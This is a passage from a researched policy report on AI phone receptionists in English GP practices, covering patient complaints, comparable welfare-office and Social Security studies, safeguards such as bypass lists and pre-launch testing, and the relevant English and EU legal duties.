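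The navigator understood the problem but chose the wrong member of staff to deal with it, and the coroner saw no evidence of clear guidance on whom to choose. Even simple software could have avoided this mistake if the practice had given it a list of staff who could advise on children. The chief executive of SSP Health, which runs both this practice and Hamilton's, replied that most English surgeries work the same way.

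Coroners' reports are a poor guide to how such deaths are distributed. Patient Safety Learning's *Concern raised over death of five patients seen remotely by GPs* describes five reports that a single coroner, who also investigated Hamilton's death, wrote about remote GP care. A cluster of warnings from Greater Manchester may reflect that coroner's concerns as much as the quality of care there.

### Callers whose speech the software could not follow

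Emma, made by QuantumLoopAI, has drawn more public complaints than any other AI phone receptionist in England. In August 2026, local watchdogs in South Yorkshire reported what patients had told them about it.

The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes the most serious of these complaints, which came from a woman recovering from a stroke. The stroke had left her with fragmented speech and a weakened right side. She could hold the handset with only one hand, so she needed the speakerphone, but the software asked her not to use it. After several attempts to book an appointment, she registered with another practice. Her old practice has since withdrawn the system.

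This was a failure of information at the first step, because the software couldn't turn her speech into words. The practice was partly responsible too. Since 2016 a national standard has required practices to record and meet patients' communication needs, and a stroke patient with impaired speech is an obvious person to ask. A receptionist might also have struggled to understand her, but could have guessed from her broken speech that something was wrong, and probably wouldn't have objected to the speakerphone.

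Far more people complained about accents, the problem Healthwatch Doncaster heard about most. The software couldn't understand one patient's answers in four separate calls, and she nearly gave up. At one practice it couldn't take down a patient's postcode. When it is unsure, it asks callers to spell words out, sometimes with the "M for Mike" alphabet. This is sensible because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But the callers who have to spell are mostly those with the strongest accents or with names that are uncommon in English, and few people can spell their own medication.

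Kym Gleeson, the manager of Healthwatch Rotherham, pointed out that accents vary a good deal even within South Yorkshire. Many human receptionists live nearby and speak the same way as their callers, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with judgement. Better speech recognition could remove that advantage. Neither the watchdogs nor the supplier gave an error rate for Yorkshire callers, so its current size is unknown.

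### A call that counted as answered

Another patient had already tried an app, which offered her an appointment a week away. She felt she needed to be seen that day, so she rang. She was in serious pain, and the software kept repeating itself because it couldn't understand her. She ended up in tears. After she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to a hospital emergency department, and she hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster noted that the figures the practice receives would show the call as answered.

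Healthwatch Doncaster doesn't describe her symptoms or say whether she went to hospital, so it's hard to say whether the advice to go to an emergency department was wrong. It may have been the safe choice. The clearer failure is that she was audibly crying on the line, but the message didn't include this and nobody who could help knew.

Call abandonment figures can also mislead. Callers who give up while waiting in a queue count as abandoned calls. With a system that answers at once, almost nobody waits in a queue, so a practice's abandonment rate will fall as soon as it switches over, even if just as many callers as before end up without help.

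HSSIB, the coroner and the watchdogs describe almost no incidents in which software clearly reached the wrong conclusion from the right facts. This is partly because most of these systems leave the decision to staff, and partly because such mistakes are hard for patients to see. If a program wrongly puts someone in next week's queue, they receive an ordinary message with a date in it and usually recover. One possible exception is Care Opinion's *Unable to book an appointment*, in which a patient says that an AI system can't understand the nuances of certain conditions and limits whether patients are offered an appointment. But the patient can't know how the system reached its answer, and also describes being passed back and forth between the practice and 111, which people at least partly caused.

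### The queue at the door

At one practice, patients who couldn't use Emma, the AI phone receptionist, began arriving before the doors opened at eight. They took the same-day appointments while other patients were still answering the software's questions by phone. By the time staff reached the callers, no appointments were left. The callers complained of queue jumping, and patients became much more aggressive towards reception staff.

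The practice responded by ending same-day bookings in person, the one method that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off. A Sheffield practice also tried such a system and stopped using it.

The problem arose because people had designed the software to take messages without giving it the authority to reserve appointments, while a receptionist at the desk could book one on the spot. Callers and walk-in patients were competing for the same slots under different rules, which favoured whoever could get to the building. If the practice had sorted everybody by urgency, arriving in person would have given patients no advantage.

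Some patients left for other practices, and others stayed away. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one patient told Healthwatch Rotherham about hanging up and not trying to book at all. Why that patient wanted an appointment is unknown. Patients who leave don't appear in a practice's complaints, so complaints could fall as a practice loses its most frustrated patients.

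### Practices and patients that prefer it

Other practices have done well with the same kind of software. At one, the most common complaint in every patient survey was not being able to get through on the phone. It brought in an AI phone receptionist against Healthwatch Doncaster's advice, put a lot of work into running it, and still uses it successfully. At a practice in Barnsley, staff morale collapsed at first, the local accent caused real problems, and early on the manager wanted to stop. Six months later she said she would do it again. Doctors at a practice in North Lincolnshire say they now contact most patients within hours, according to Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery*, although some patients reported mistakes with their dates of birth.

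Staff, like software, make identity errors. HSSIB saw several cases in which they had put an online request into the wrong patient's notes while copying it by hand.

Many patients, especially younger ones, told Healthwatch Doncaster that they much preferred the new system. They can say what they need and get a reply later, without ringing at eight or explaining themselves to a receptionist. Even in Rotherham, Gleeson said that Emma had sped up calls overall and was a good system in that respect, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). Gleeson was concerned about people who don't want to give an AI their details or who feel vulnerable because they are ill.

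Patients who speak little English could gain the most. The supplier says Emma can hold a conversation in 17 other languages and that the doctor receives the account in English. Usually a relative rings instead, and may get the details wrong or be someone the patient doesn't want to tell. American cancer clinics often turned away callers who spoke Mandarin, so software that carried on in the caller's language could be a big improvement. But at one practice Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to, nobody knew whether a patient had ever used the feature. These reports include no published test of its accuracy, and some developers of online forms told HSSIB that they had left out translation because they feared mistakes.

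Healthwatch Doncaster concluded that results depended mainly on how a practice set up and maintained the system. That would explain why the same technology succeeded in one place and failed in another, and many of the causes of complaint were settings that practices could change. It is a weaker explanation for the trouble with accents, which the Barnsley practice also had.

QuantumLoopAI replied that Emma makes no clinical decisions and was trained on a wide range of accents and dialects. The company said that Emma transfers callers it can't understand to reception, and that anyone can ask for a member of staff at any time. Patients have described repeating themselves until they gave up, which suggests that the transfer doesn't always happen soon enough. Healthwatch Doncaster found that each practice decides how many times a caller has to ask for a person, so the company's account and the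 patients' accounts may be accurate for different practices.

The company also said that more than 90% of callers had noticed an improvement. It did not explain how it had asked them, and callers who hung up in distress are unlikely to have answered a survey. The watchdogs' evidence overrepresents bad experiences because, as Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledged, people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong. Their totals also can't be used to calculate a complaint rate. Healthwatch Sheffield's *Key insights from February*, for example, draws on feedback from 253 people on many subjects, including dentistry, hospital parking and AI on GP phones.

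The BBC and the Guardian both covered the Rotherham complaints, and other outlets followed. Landymore and The Next Web quote the same patient who hung up, so several headlines can come from a few conversations with one watchdog. All of the incidents here are from England, probably in part because public bodies there collect and publish complaints. Clinics in other countries use similar software, and the absence of reports from them is not evidence that it works better there.

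To find out how common these failures are, the supplier and the practices could count the callers at each practice who had to repeat an answer, asked for a person or hung up before finishing. They could then ring a sample of those who hung up to ask what they had wanted. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost nobody counts the people who give up.

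## What happened where front-line staff were replaced

Few clinics count the patients who give up, but benefits agencies record everyone they pay, so researchers can count the people who drop off the rolls after an agency replaces its front-line staff. Economists have done this for welfare and disability offices in the United States and Canada.

### Indiana's caseworkers

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications for the state's welfare programmes. Until then, each family had a local caseworker who guided them through the application in person. Under the contract, about 1,500 of the state welfare agency's 2,200 staff moved to IBM's call centres, and families applied online or by phone. The state hoped to cut costs and fraud, and officials thought personal relationships between caseworkers and families encouraged fraud.

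IBM's system reached 12 mostly rural Indiana counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. The state then halted the roll-out because the system was performing badly, so 33 of its 92 counties never switched. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used those 33 to estimate what would have happened without the change, but left out the two most populous because they were too unlike the rest.

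They compared counties that kept their caseworkers with counties that lost them, because a recession was pushing enrolment up across the state. Suppose food assistance enrolment had grown by 20% where caseworkers stayed and by 2% where they left. The method would count this as a 15% loss, even though enrolment rose in both groups. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Food assistance enrolment had done so for 18 years before the roll-out, and adding border counties from neighbouring states to the comparison barely changed the result.

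| Programme | How often people must renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Gap six years after the roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash for poor families with children) | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| SNAP (food assistance) | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3%, which could be chance |
| Medicaid (health insurance) | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

The Medicaid figures are the least certain. Counties switched in groups, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this, they could not rule out that the fall in Medicaid enrollment over the first three years was due to chance.

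Renewals seem to explain why the losses differed so much. Among people who received all three benefits, enrolment over three years fell by 11.5% for TANF, which pays cash, by 4.2% for SNAP, and hardly at all for Medicaid. People had to renew TANF most often, and hospitals and doctors had a reason to help them stay on Medicaid.

Each caseworker used to look after a list of families. Under the new system, staff picked tasks from a computerised queue, and a family spoke to a different person on every call. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters turning people down didn't say what the mistake was. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents, and one missing document could be enough to get an application refused. Staff who fell behind sometimes recommended refusing an application early to make their processing times look better.

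One woman in Indiana missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but it cut off her benefits anyway. The story comes from the state's lawsuit against IBM, so Indiana had reason to pick the worst cases, but it is a clear example of an exception to the usual process. Either nobody at the call centre had the authority to rebook the interview, or nobody used that authority.

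People who left SNAP in the counties that had switched had incomes 7.9% lower and disability rates 5.1% higher than people who left it elsewhere. Among new applicants, however, the system mostly deterred those who needed the help less, so a study of applicants alone would have made it look well targeted. Some of the people it screened out may not have qualified, since the share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008.

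After two years, Indiana's governor conceded that replacing caseworkers with call centres "just didn't work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). He cancelled the privatisation contract in late 2009, and the state went back to deciding cases in local offices, where applicants had more chances to meet a caseworker.

### Closed Social Security offices

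The US Social Security Administration runs about 1,230 local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. Their job is a little like a receptionist's because they check work history and income and gather medical records but don't decide who is disabled.

The agency closed 118 of these offices from 2000 onwards. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later, rather than with areas where the agency never wanted to close an office. Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Neither had recovered two years later.

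The people who stopped applying were often those who would have qualified.

| Applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at once, might recover | 17% |
| Approved at once, not expected to recover | 3% |
| Left school without a diploma | 14% |
| College graduates | 5% |

People with the most severe conditions mostly applied anyway. The biggest loss was among people with good cases that an examiner might not recognize at first, and receptionists tend to miss the same kind of case on the phone. But Deshpande and Li had to assume that closing an office didn't change how the agency classified applicants. If people with less help sent in weaker applications and lost appeals they would once have won, some of the 34% did apply and were turned down, which still left qualified people without benefits.

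Online applications rose by about 14% after an office closed, but they had made up only about one in thirteen applications, so the increase replaced few of those lost. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at neighbouring offices, where waits grew by nearly five minutes. They attribute 4% to the longer drive and the remaining 42% to other burdens of switching offices. Applications also fell in the areas around those neighbouring offices, even though their own offices had stayed open.

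Other studies find losses of a similar size but disagree about who is affected. British Columbia cut its welfare offices from 128 to 64 while it moved the work to phone lines and a website. In *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, Hicks (2025) found that a closure cut the local welfare caseload by 11.5%. Disability caseloads fell by only 1.6%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the closures made little difference to how needy the remaining recipients were. Staff there had been a barrier, because they could ask applicants throughout the first assessment whether they really wanted to continue.

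*The Intersection of Place and Need* (Bitler, Cook and colleagues, 2025) also examines Indiana, where food-assistance offices often move when their leases expire. When an office left a neighbourhood, local SNAP cases fell by 7% to 9% over two years, even though people could already apply online. The researchers also surveyed offices in Indiana and other states and found that applying in person was still the most common method. One office reported that 80% of its applications were made that way.

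### How far this applies to clinics

None of these changes involved modern AI. Indiana replaced caseworkers with other people who worked by phone and used task-tracking software. Most staff from the closed Social Security offices could move to another office. The studies measure what happens when people lose a local staff member who helps them, so they can't show how well a capable program would do that job.

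A current language model could probably have prevented some of Indiana's failures. It could have answered every call, read the backlog of paperwork and told a family which document was missing. But it couldn't have rebooked the cancer patient's interview unless the state had allowed it to.

The outcome is also different, because enrolment records show whether somebody got a benefit but not whether a sick person waited too long. Applying for welfare in British Columbia could take up to thirty forms, whereas a patient only has to describe a problem. A patient who gives up may also go to a pharmacist or an emergency department, or ring again when the illness gets worse, so a clinic might lose fewer people than a welfare office. The harm would then appear in another service's records.

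The pattern of repeated renewals probably carries over to clinics. In Indiana, losses were largest in the programme that made people deal with the system most often. At a clinic, the people who deal with it most often would be patients with several long-term illnesses, who have to request prescriptions, tests and reviews all year. A small chance of failure at each request adds up for them, while a healthy person who makes one request a year may notice nothing.

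A clinic's total number of requests can rise while some patients stop making them, so researchers would need to compare clinics that switch at different times and follow individual patients.

### An AI phone line at a public agency

Social Security has since put AI on its national phone line, where many callers are old or disabled. The program converses with callers and can answer 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. The line served 68 million callers in 2025, 65% more than the year before, and the average wait to speak to a person fell to about seven minutes by September.

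That average counts anyone who accepted a call-back as having waited zero minutes, though call-backs took about an hour in September. Callers who stayed on the line until somebody answered waited 19 minutes on average. About 25 million calls over the year ended without service, and the waiting times exclude them.

Staff also did some of the work that appears to have been done by the software. In July 2025 the agency began moving about 1,000 local office staff a day onto the phones, and the average phone wait dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. Staff assigned to the phones can't serve visitors that day. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), an American think tank, says that people who need a local office now face delays. The Social Security Administration's *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements* reports that the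 average wait for visitors fell by nearly 30%. Both could be true if fewer people get appointments but those who do wait less once they arrive. The auditors didn't check the local offices.

It is also unclear whether callers who spoke only to the program got what they needed. In the agency's survey, 87% of those who answered said the first contact had settled their problem, but the agency offers that survey only to callers who talked to an employee.

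KFF Health News describes a former Social Security employee who called to ask how to prevent his disabled son from receiving overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The program gave him stock answers to general questions and ignored his key presses, until it seemed to break down and put him through to a person. Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers who studied disability claimants' experiences found that the system often misinterpreted callers' stated reasons for ringing. The research is qualitative and can't give an error rate, but it matches what patients in South Yorkshire told the watchdogs about Emma.

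### Whether the jobs are surviving

Indiana removed its caseworkers although families still needed them, so a job's disappearance is no better evidence about what software can do than its survival.

US official projections for 2024 to 2034 show total employment growing by 3.1%, with many new openings in health care and further decline in customer service, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Clinic receptionists work in both fields, so neither trend is enough to predict what will happen to their jobs.

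Call centres do the work closest to a clinic's phone line, and Fortune (2026) reported that offshore call-centre work was still growing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that AI makes it easier to hire workers abroad by removing language barriers. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, pointed instead to AI's weaknesses.

The argument from price predicts that expensive workers will lose their jobs first, which would fit customer service jobs shrinking in the United States while call centres grow abroad. But English receptionists earn at or near the minimum wage, and replacing them has not been cheap. The practice manager whose AI phone receptionist cost as much as a full-time employee told Healthwatch Doncaster that she would rather have the employee. Another practice wrote to its patients that its system cost more than a receptionist.

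*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a very different estimate of $2 to $10 a call for people and pennies for AI. The gap may arise because a practice pays the supplier's price, not the cost of running the software. The practice also has to pay somebody to check the system's output for mistakes and ask for corrections, which Healthwatch Doncaster says is realistically a full-time job. A supplier could spread much of that work over thousands of practices, so the cost for each could fall a long way even if the software's judgement didn't improve.

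Slow adoption probably explains a good deal too. Most of these phone systems are new, and the longest-running one that Healthwatch Doncaster found had been in use for six months when a manager described her experience with it. A practice may keep all its staff until it trusts the software, then not replace people who leave. One practice that reported no cuts still has eight receptionists for more than 16,600 patients, but it is too early to know whether it will still have eight in three years.

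Counting redundancies can hide what software has replaced, because software that fills an empty post doesn't make anyone redundant. One practice brought in Emma because it was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them and couldn't pay enough to keep them. Staff hours per patient would be a better measure, as long as it included time at the front desk, where practices had to put more people once the phones went quiet.

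Of the reasons why clinics have kept their staff, the need for judgement has the least direct support. The best evidence is that some organisations have reversed course, as Indiana did. The LessWrong post also mentions companies that let call-centre workers go and soon rehired them, but it argues that the technology isn't ready yet, which may change. The English practices that switched off their AI phone receptionists had trouble with callers the software couldn't understand and with a rush for appointments at the door, and neither problem shows that the software judged patients badly. Better speech recognition and a fairer way of sharing out appointments might have kept those systems running. The practice that adopted Emma because it couldn't find receptionists has turned it off and still has the staffing problem.

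## Safeguards for patients whom automated intake fails

Practices that gave up on AI phone receptionists did so largely because the software couldn't understand some callers. These callers are a minority, so their problems barely affect a practice's overall results. Suppose 1,000 people ring a practice, and 50 of them have impaired speech or a strong accent. If the software takes a usable request from 98% of the other 950 callers and 60% of the 50, it succeeds on 961 calls, or 96.1%. The 50 callers account for 20 of the 39 failures, and their calls are 20 times as likely to fail as anyone else's.

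The overall figure can even rise while these callers do worse, as in this invented update to the software.

| Version | Other callers served (of 950) | Callers with impaired speech or a strong accent served (of 50) | All callers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 931 | 30 | 96.1% |
| Updated | 940 | 25 | 96.5% |

A supplier that looked only at the last column would release the update.

The same kind of gap appears in real test results. The language model that Heerschap and colleagues tested on emergency records under-triaged 13.1% of patients overall, but 67.1% of those whom nurses had put in the most urgent category. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because software can't rate such patients too high, and nearly all of those it underrated were only one level too low. Still, a hospital that saw only the 13.1% wouldn't know that the software had underrated two thirds of its most urgent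 patients.

### Ways past the software

Healthwatch Doncaster found that any practice using an AI phone receptionist can keep a list of numbers, often called a bypass list, so that calls from them go straight to a person. A stroke patient on the list doesn't depend on the software understanding her speech. Practice managers described the list as one of the most valuable things they have. It also takes little staff time. In the example above, a list covering half of the 50 callers would prevent about 10 of the 20 failures and add only 25 calls to the receptionists' work.

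But almost no patients know that the list exists. Healthwatch Doncaster dealt with complaints about vulnerable patients because nobody had told them or their worried relatives that these patients were already on it. At some practices, patients can ask to join only by email or online form, so they have to use one digital system to avoid another. The list works by phone number, so a patient who borrows her daughter's mobile gets the software again. A practice could add numbers itself by searching its records for patients with speech or hearing problems, but that would miss people with strong accents or somebody who had a stroke last week.

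Callers who aren't on the list can ask for a person, and the practice decides how many times they have to ask. Some clinicians argue that once should be enough. None of the sources here compares the settings, but a simple calculation supports a low number. If the software recognised a particular caller's request 60% of the time, 60% of such callers would get through on the first try when one request is enough, but only about 22% would get through in three tries when the practice requires three.

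The callers who most need a person may be the ones whose requests the software can't understand. It should therefore transfer callers after it fails to understand one or two answers, even if they haven't asked for a person. Emma's supplier says that the software transfers such callers, so a practice needs to find out how many failures it allows first. Callers could also reach reception without speaking if the software always transferred them when they pressed a particular key.

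Practices can also choose words that trigger an immediate transfer. Healthwatch Doncaster's examples are asking for reception, saying you need to book a follow-up, and saying the practice asked you to ring back. These work well for callers who have a simple reason to talk to somebody and don't need the software's questions, but badly for anyone who doesn't know the words. One patient said, "It should not be a guessing game. The weakest will fail," and several older patients said they were frightened of saying the wrong thing and being cut off.

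A practice could publish the words, though impatient callers would learn them too. Adding symptoms such as "chest pain" to the list would help some people in danger, but only if they mention the symptom, which the man with the cough wouldn't do.

### Patients without the internet

Some AI phone receptionists finish a call by texting a link, which is useless to a caller without a smartphone or the internet. Healthwatch Doncaster asked suppliers what happens if a caller says at the start that they can't use a link. The caller doesn't automatically reach a person. Practices can change this setting, but most had never thought to check it.

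The health minister Stephen Kinnock told Parliament in January 2026 that patients in England must always be able to phone or visit, and that online tools are an addition, according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026). But Tomlinson (2026), in *GPs found to have 'forced elderly to book appointments online'*, reports a survey of more than 900 people by Re-engage, a charity for lonely older people, in which about a third of people aged 75 or over said they had been made to use an online form. The true share could be lower, because people who had a bad experience may have been readier to answer. Tomlinson also reports that there was no evidence that any practice had been penalised.

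Some patients also give up on phoning or visiting their practice even though they still can. HSSIB found people in different parts of the country who believed that they could no longer get care from their practice unless they went online. NHS England has tried a cheap remedy in Humber and North Yorkshire. Its *General Practice Inclusive Access Routes* describes a pilot that gave practices leaflets and other materials explaining that patients could phone, visit or use the online form.

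The front desk is the last resort for people who can't manage the phone software or the form. Closing it to bookings, as one South Yorkshire practice did, removes that safeguard. Keeping it open takes extra staff, and the practice has to sort visitors and callers by the same rule, or the queue at the door will come back. A desk also doesn't help housebound patients.

A staffed desk and an ordinary phone line are also useful when the software breaks down. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) advises practices to agree in advance what will happen then, and suggests asking the supplier for a system that works 99.9% of the time during opening hours. English practices are open for about 2,650 hours a year, so this standard allows less than three hours of failure a year. An outage of that length on a Monday morning would cut off a large share of the week's urgent callers.

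### Counting the people who hang up

Practices need to count intake failures to fix them, and the national figures for England leave many out. NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, August 2026* (2026) covers 27.2 million calls to 5,327 practices. It classes 89.6% as dealt with and 10.4%, about 2.8 million, as not dealt with because the caller hung up while queuing for a member of staff.

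The calls that practices "dealt with" include 25.3% that ended during the automated messages, before the caller joined a queue. Some of those callers pressed a button for another service or heard what they needed, and others gave up. NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony in General Practice*, which explains the definitions, puts both groups in the same category. If one in five of these callers gave up, counting them would raise the share of calls not dealt with from 10% to about 15%. A practice could also improve its figure by lengthening its recorded message so that more people hang up before they reach the queue.

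AI phone receptionists make the figures even harder to interpret. The national definition of an answered call requires a person at the practice to answer it, so there is no obvious category for a call that software completes. In February 2026, NHS England warned practices that they and their phone companies may no longer know how many calls come in, and that this could breach the contract, which requires practices to supply such data. Pulse's *GPs told to ensure they are not breaching contract* drew a sceptical response from GPs, one of whom suspected phone companies of using the issue to keep out competitors. Even if that is right, a practice that doesn't know how many people rang can't work out how many failed to get help.

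Practices can reduce abandoned calls without AI by using call data to schedule staff. At a practice in Warwickshire, staff used data from the phone system to find the busiest times and scheduled more receptionists for them. Abandoned calls fell from 247 a day to 17, according to HTN's *92 percent of GP practices in England have cloud-based telephony in place* (2024). NHS England chose this practice as a case study, so others probably gained less.

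### Finding and correcting the software's mistakes

Healthwatch Doncaster found that the practices where the system had gone well had put a particular person in charge of finding its errors and getting them corrected, while those whose patients were still struggling after six months had not. Well-run practices may be more likely both to appoint somebody and to succeed anyway, so the appointment may not fully explain the difference. But errors such as a wrongly recorded postcode go uncorrected unless somebody reports them.

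The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects English practices, expects more formal safeguards. It looks for a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician trained in digital safety, a written hazard log, and a system for investigating mistakes and reporting them to the developer. Surrey & Sussex LMCs, which represent local GPs, said in advice on AI note-taking software that it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own officer. They recommended that the local NHS fund a GP to do the job for many practices.

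An officer shared in this way would know the software well, but might not know that a particular patient always says she is fine, even when she isn't. Whoever does the job also needs to listen to some of the calls, because reviewing only the written requests would miss callers who hung up before the software had written one.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted replies

Most practices rely on a different kind of review, in which a member of staff reads every request and makes the decision before anything happens. How much this protects patients depends on how well staff catch the machine's errors.

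In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient portal messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

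In each of the four faulty AI-drafted patient messages, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error. On average, doctors missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Yet 90% of the doctors thought the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

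The study was a small simulation with invented patients, and the doctors may take more care over people they know. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the study can't show whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes without the drafts. Doctors in real clinics do seem warier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. But a doctor can shorten a draft and make it friendlier without noticing an error in it.

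Experiments with X-rays also suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but 45.5% when a later rating was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A receptionist reading a request that software has already marked "routine" is in a similar position but has less training.

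Careful checking also takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and found that correcting a draft can take longer than writing a reply (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A practice that bought software to save time will therefore be tempted to check less.

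### Facts the reviewer never receives

The doctors in the simulation had the patient's own message beside the draft, so a careful reader could find the mistakes. A person reviewing intake often has nothing to compare the request with. If the man with the cough wrongly tells the software that he isn't short of breath, the request will record that, and even a doctor who reads it carefully will let him wait.

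Suppose a practice receives 20 urgent requests, and in eight of them the form or phone software did not collect the fact that shows the urgency. A reviewer who misses two thirds of what is on the page, as the doctors did, will recognise four of the 20. Even a perfect reviewer will recognise only 12. The proportion of eight in 20 is invented, but it isn't extreme, because in the Oxford trial over half of the conversations the researchers read began with a message that lacked something important.

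A reviewer can sometimes see that a fact is missing. *Using large language model to guide patients* gives the example of a patient who asks for a Covid drug without saying when the symptoms began, which the clinician needs to know before prescribing it. The clinician can write back and ask, and a review of five million portal messages found that about 30% of conversations had three or more messages. But a summary with every box filled gives no sign that anything is missing. AI drafts may also make clinicians less likely to ask. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts in the Dartmouth study often skipped follow-up questions.

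Giving the reviewer more information helps. A phone system could attach the recording to the request and note that the caller was crying or had to repeat an answer four times. A practice could also ring back a random sample of the patients whose requests it had marked as able to wait, and ask them the questions again. This would catch a few urgent cases and, more usefully, show roughly how many the practice is missing. The sample has to be fairly large, because if staff ring 100 such patients and find no urgent case, the true rate of urgent cases could still be as high as three in 100.

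### Testing before launch

A practice that tested its phone software on 100 typical callers would learn almost nothing about callers like those in the opening example. About five of the 100 would have impaired speech or a strong accent, and even if the software failed 40% of such people, all five would get through about one time in 13. Testers should therefore recruit many more of these callers than would turn up by chance. With 50 of them, a measured success rate of 60% would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish it from 98%.

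These testers should be people who actually have the difficulties in question. Accessibility Standards Canada (2025) wants disabled people to take part in designing, testing, buying and checking AI systems. Healthwatch Doncaster asks practices to consult patients before they buy, and notes that a waiting-room notice never reaches people who only phone. It also tells practices to consider who their patients are before speaking to a salesperson, since a practice with mostly older patients will need something different from one where many people speak little English.

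Experts' opinions are a poor substitute for patients' own. Heerschap and colleagues asked two clinicians and two people without medical training to rate the same conversations between triage software and simulated patients. The two groups' scores barely agreed. On a six-point scale, the lay raters scored trust in the rule-based system almost a full point lower than the clinicians did. That system did better on a readability formula, but the clinicians found the language model clearer. Two lay raters can't represent patients in general, but the result is a reason not to rely on a formula or a panel of doctors to judge whether patients will understand the software.

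The practice's receptionists should take the same test. Trained callers could present identical problems to the software and to the front desk, including at ten past eight on a Monday, and the researchers could record how many callers reached somebody who could help, how many urgent cases each side recognised, and how the results differed by accent, language and disability. Unanswered calls should count as failures of the front desk. Software that understands 60% of callers with impaired speech is unacceptable if receptionists understand 95% of them, but it could be an improvement if half of those callers never get through to a receptionist. The researchers should repeat the test after each major update, since an update can raise the average and still make things worse for some patients.

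### Legal duties in England and the EU

For a decade, England's Accessible Information Standard has set rules on patients' communication needs that come from a disability, impairment or sensory loss. It names aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. Its legal basis is the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS England's *DAPB1605* (2025). Since an update in June 2025, organisations have had to identify, record, flag, share, meet and review these needs.

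Several of the requirements apply directly to intake software. NHS England says that practices must offer contact methods that such patients can use, that their record systems must flag a patient's needs to staff, and that contracts for new administration systems must require the supplier to comply. Under the Equality Act 2010, practices must also make, and pay for, reasonable adjustments so that disabled people are not at a substantial disadvantage. If a practice can add a stroke patient's number to a bypass list at no cost, it would struggle to argue that this adjustment was unreasonable.

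The rules have two weaknesses. A national campaign in 2022 found many providers failing to meet people's needs, according to Healthwatch Warwickshire's *What's new in the updated Accessible Information Standard 2025?* (2025). The standard also doesn't cover the patients Healthwatch Doncaster heard about most, because an accent is not a disability. The Equality Act's ban on racial discrimination might protect someone with a foreign accent, but it is unlikely to help someone with a Barnsley accent.

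CQC explains that the developer and the practice must each assess the software's clinical risks, under separate NHS standards. Software that influences clinical decisions is also likely to count as a medical device, depending on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Developers can certify devices in the lowest risk class themselves, but higher classes need a formal assessment. The government was revising these rules in late 2025, and Cheung, in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, expected the new version to follow the EU's stricter approach to software.

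The EU's AI Act classes emergency healthcare patient triage as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight that a booking line doesn't carry, according to The Next Web. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. It is unclear whether a family doctor's software counts as emergency triage, and the Act doesn't bind an English practice.

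The medical device rules and the AI Act are both strictest about software that judges how ill somebody is. Most AI phone receptionists only take a message, so their suppliers can say, as Emma's does, that the product makes no clinical decisions. But most of the recorded failures happened while software was taking the message, before anybody judged how ill the patient was. In England, the duty to provide a contact method that disabled patients can use is therefore more relevant to those failures than the device rules. That duty is hard to enforce because the local NHS can't order a practice to switch its system off.

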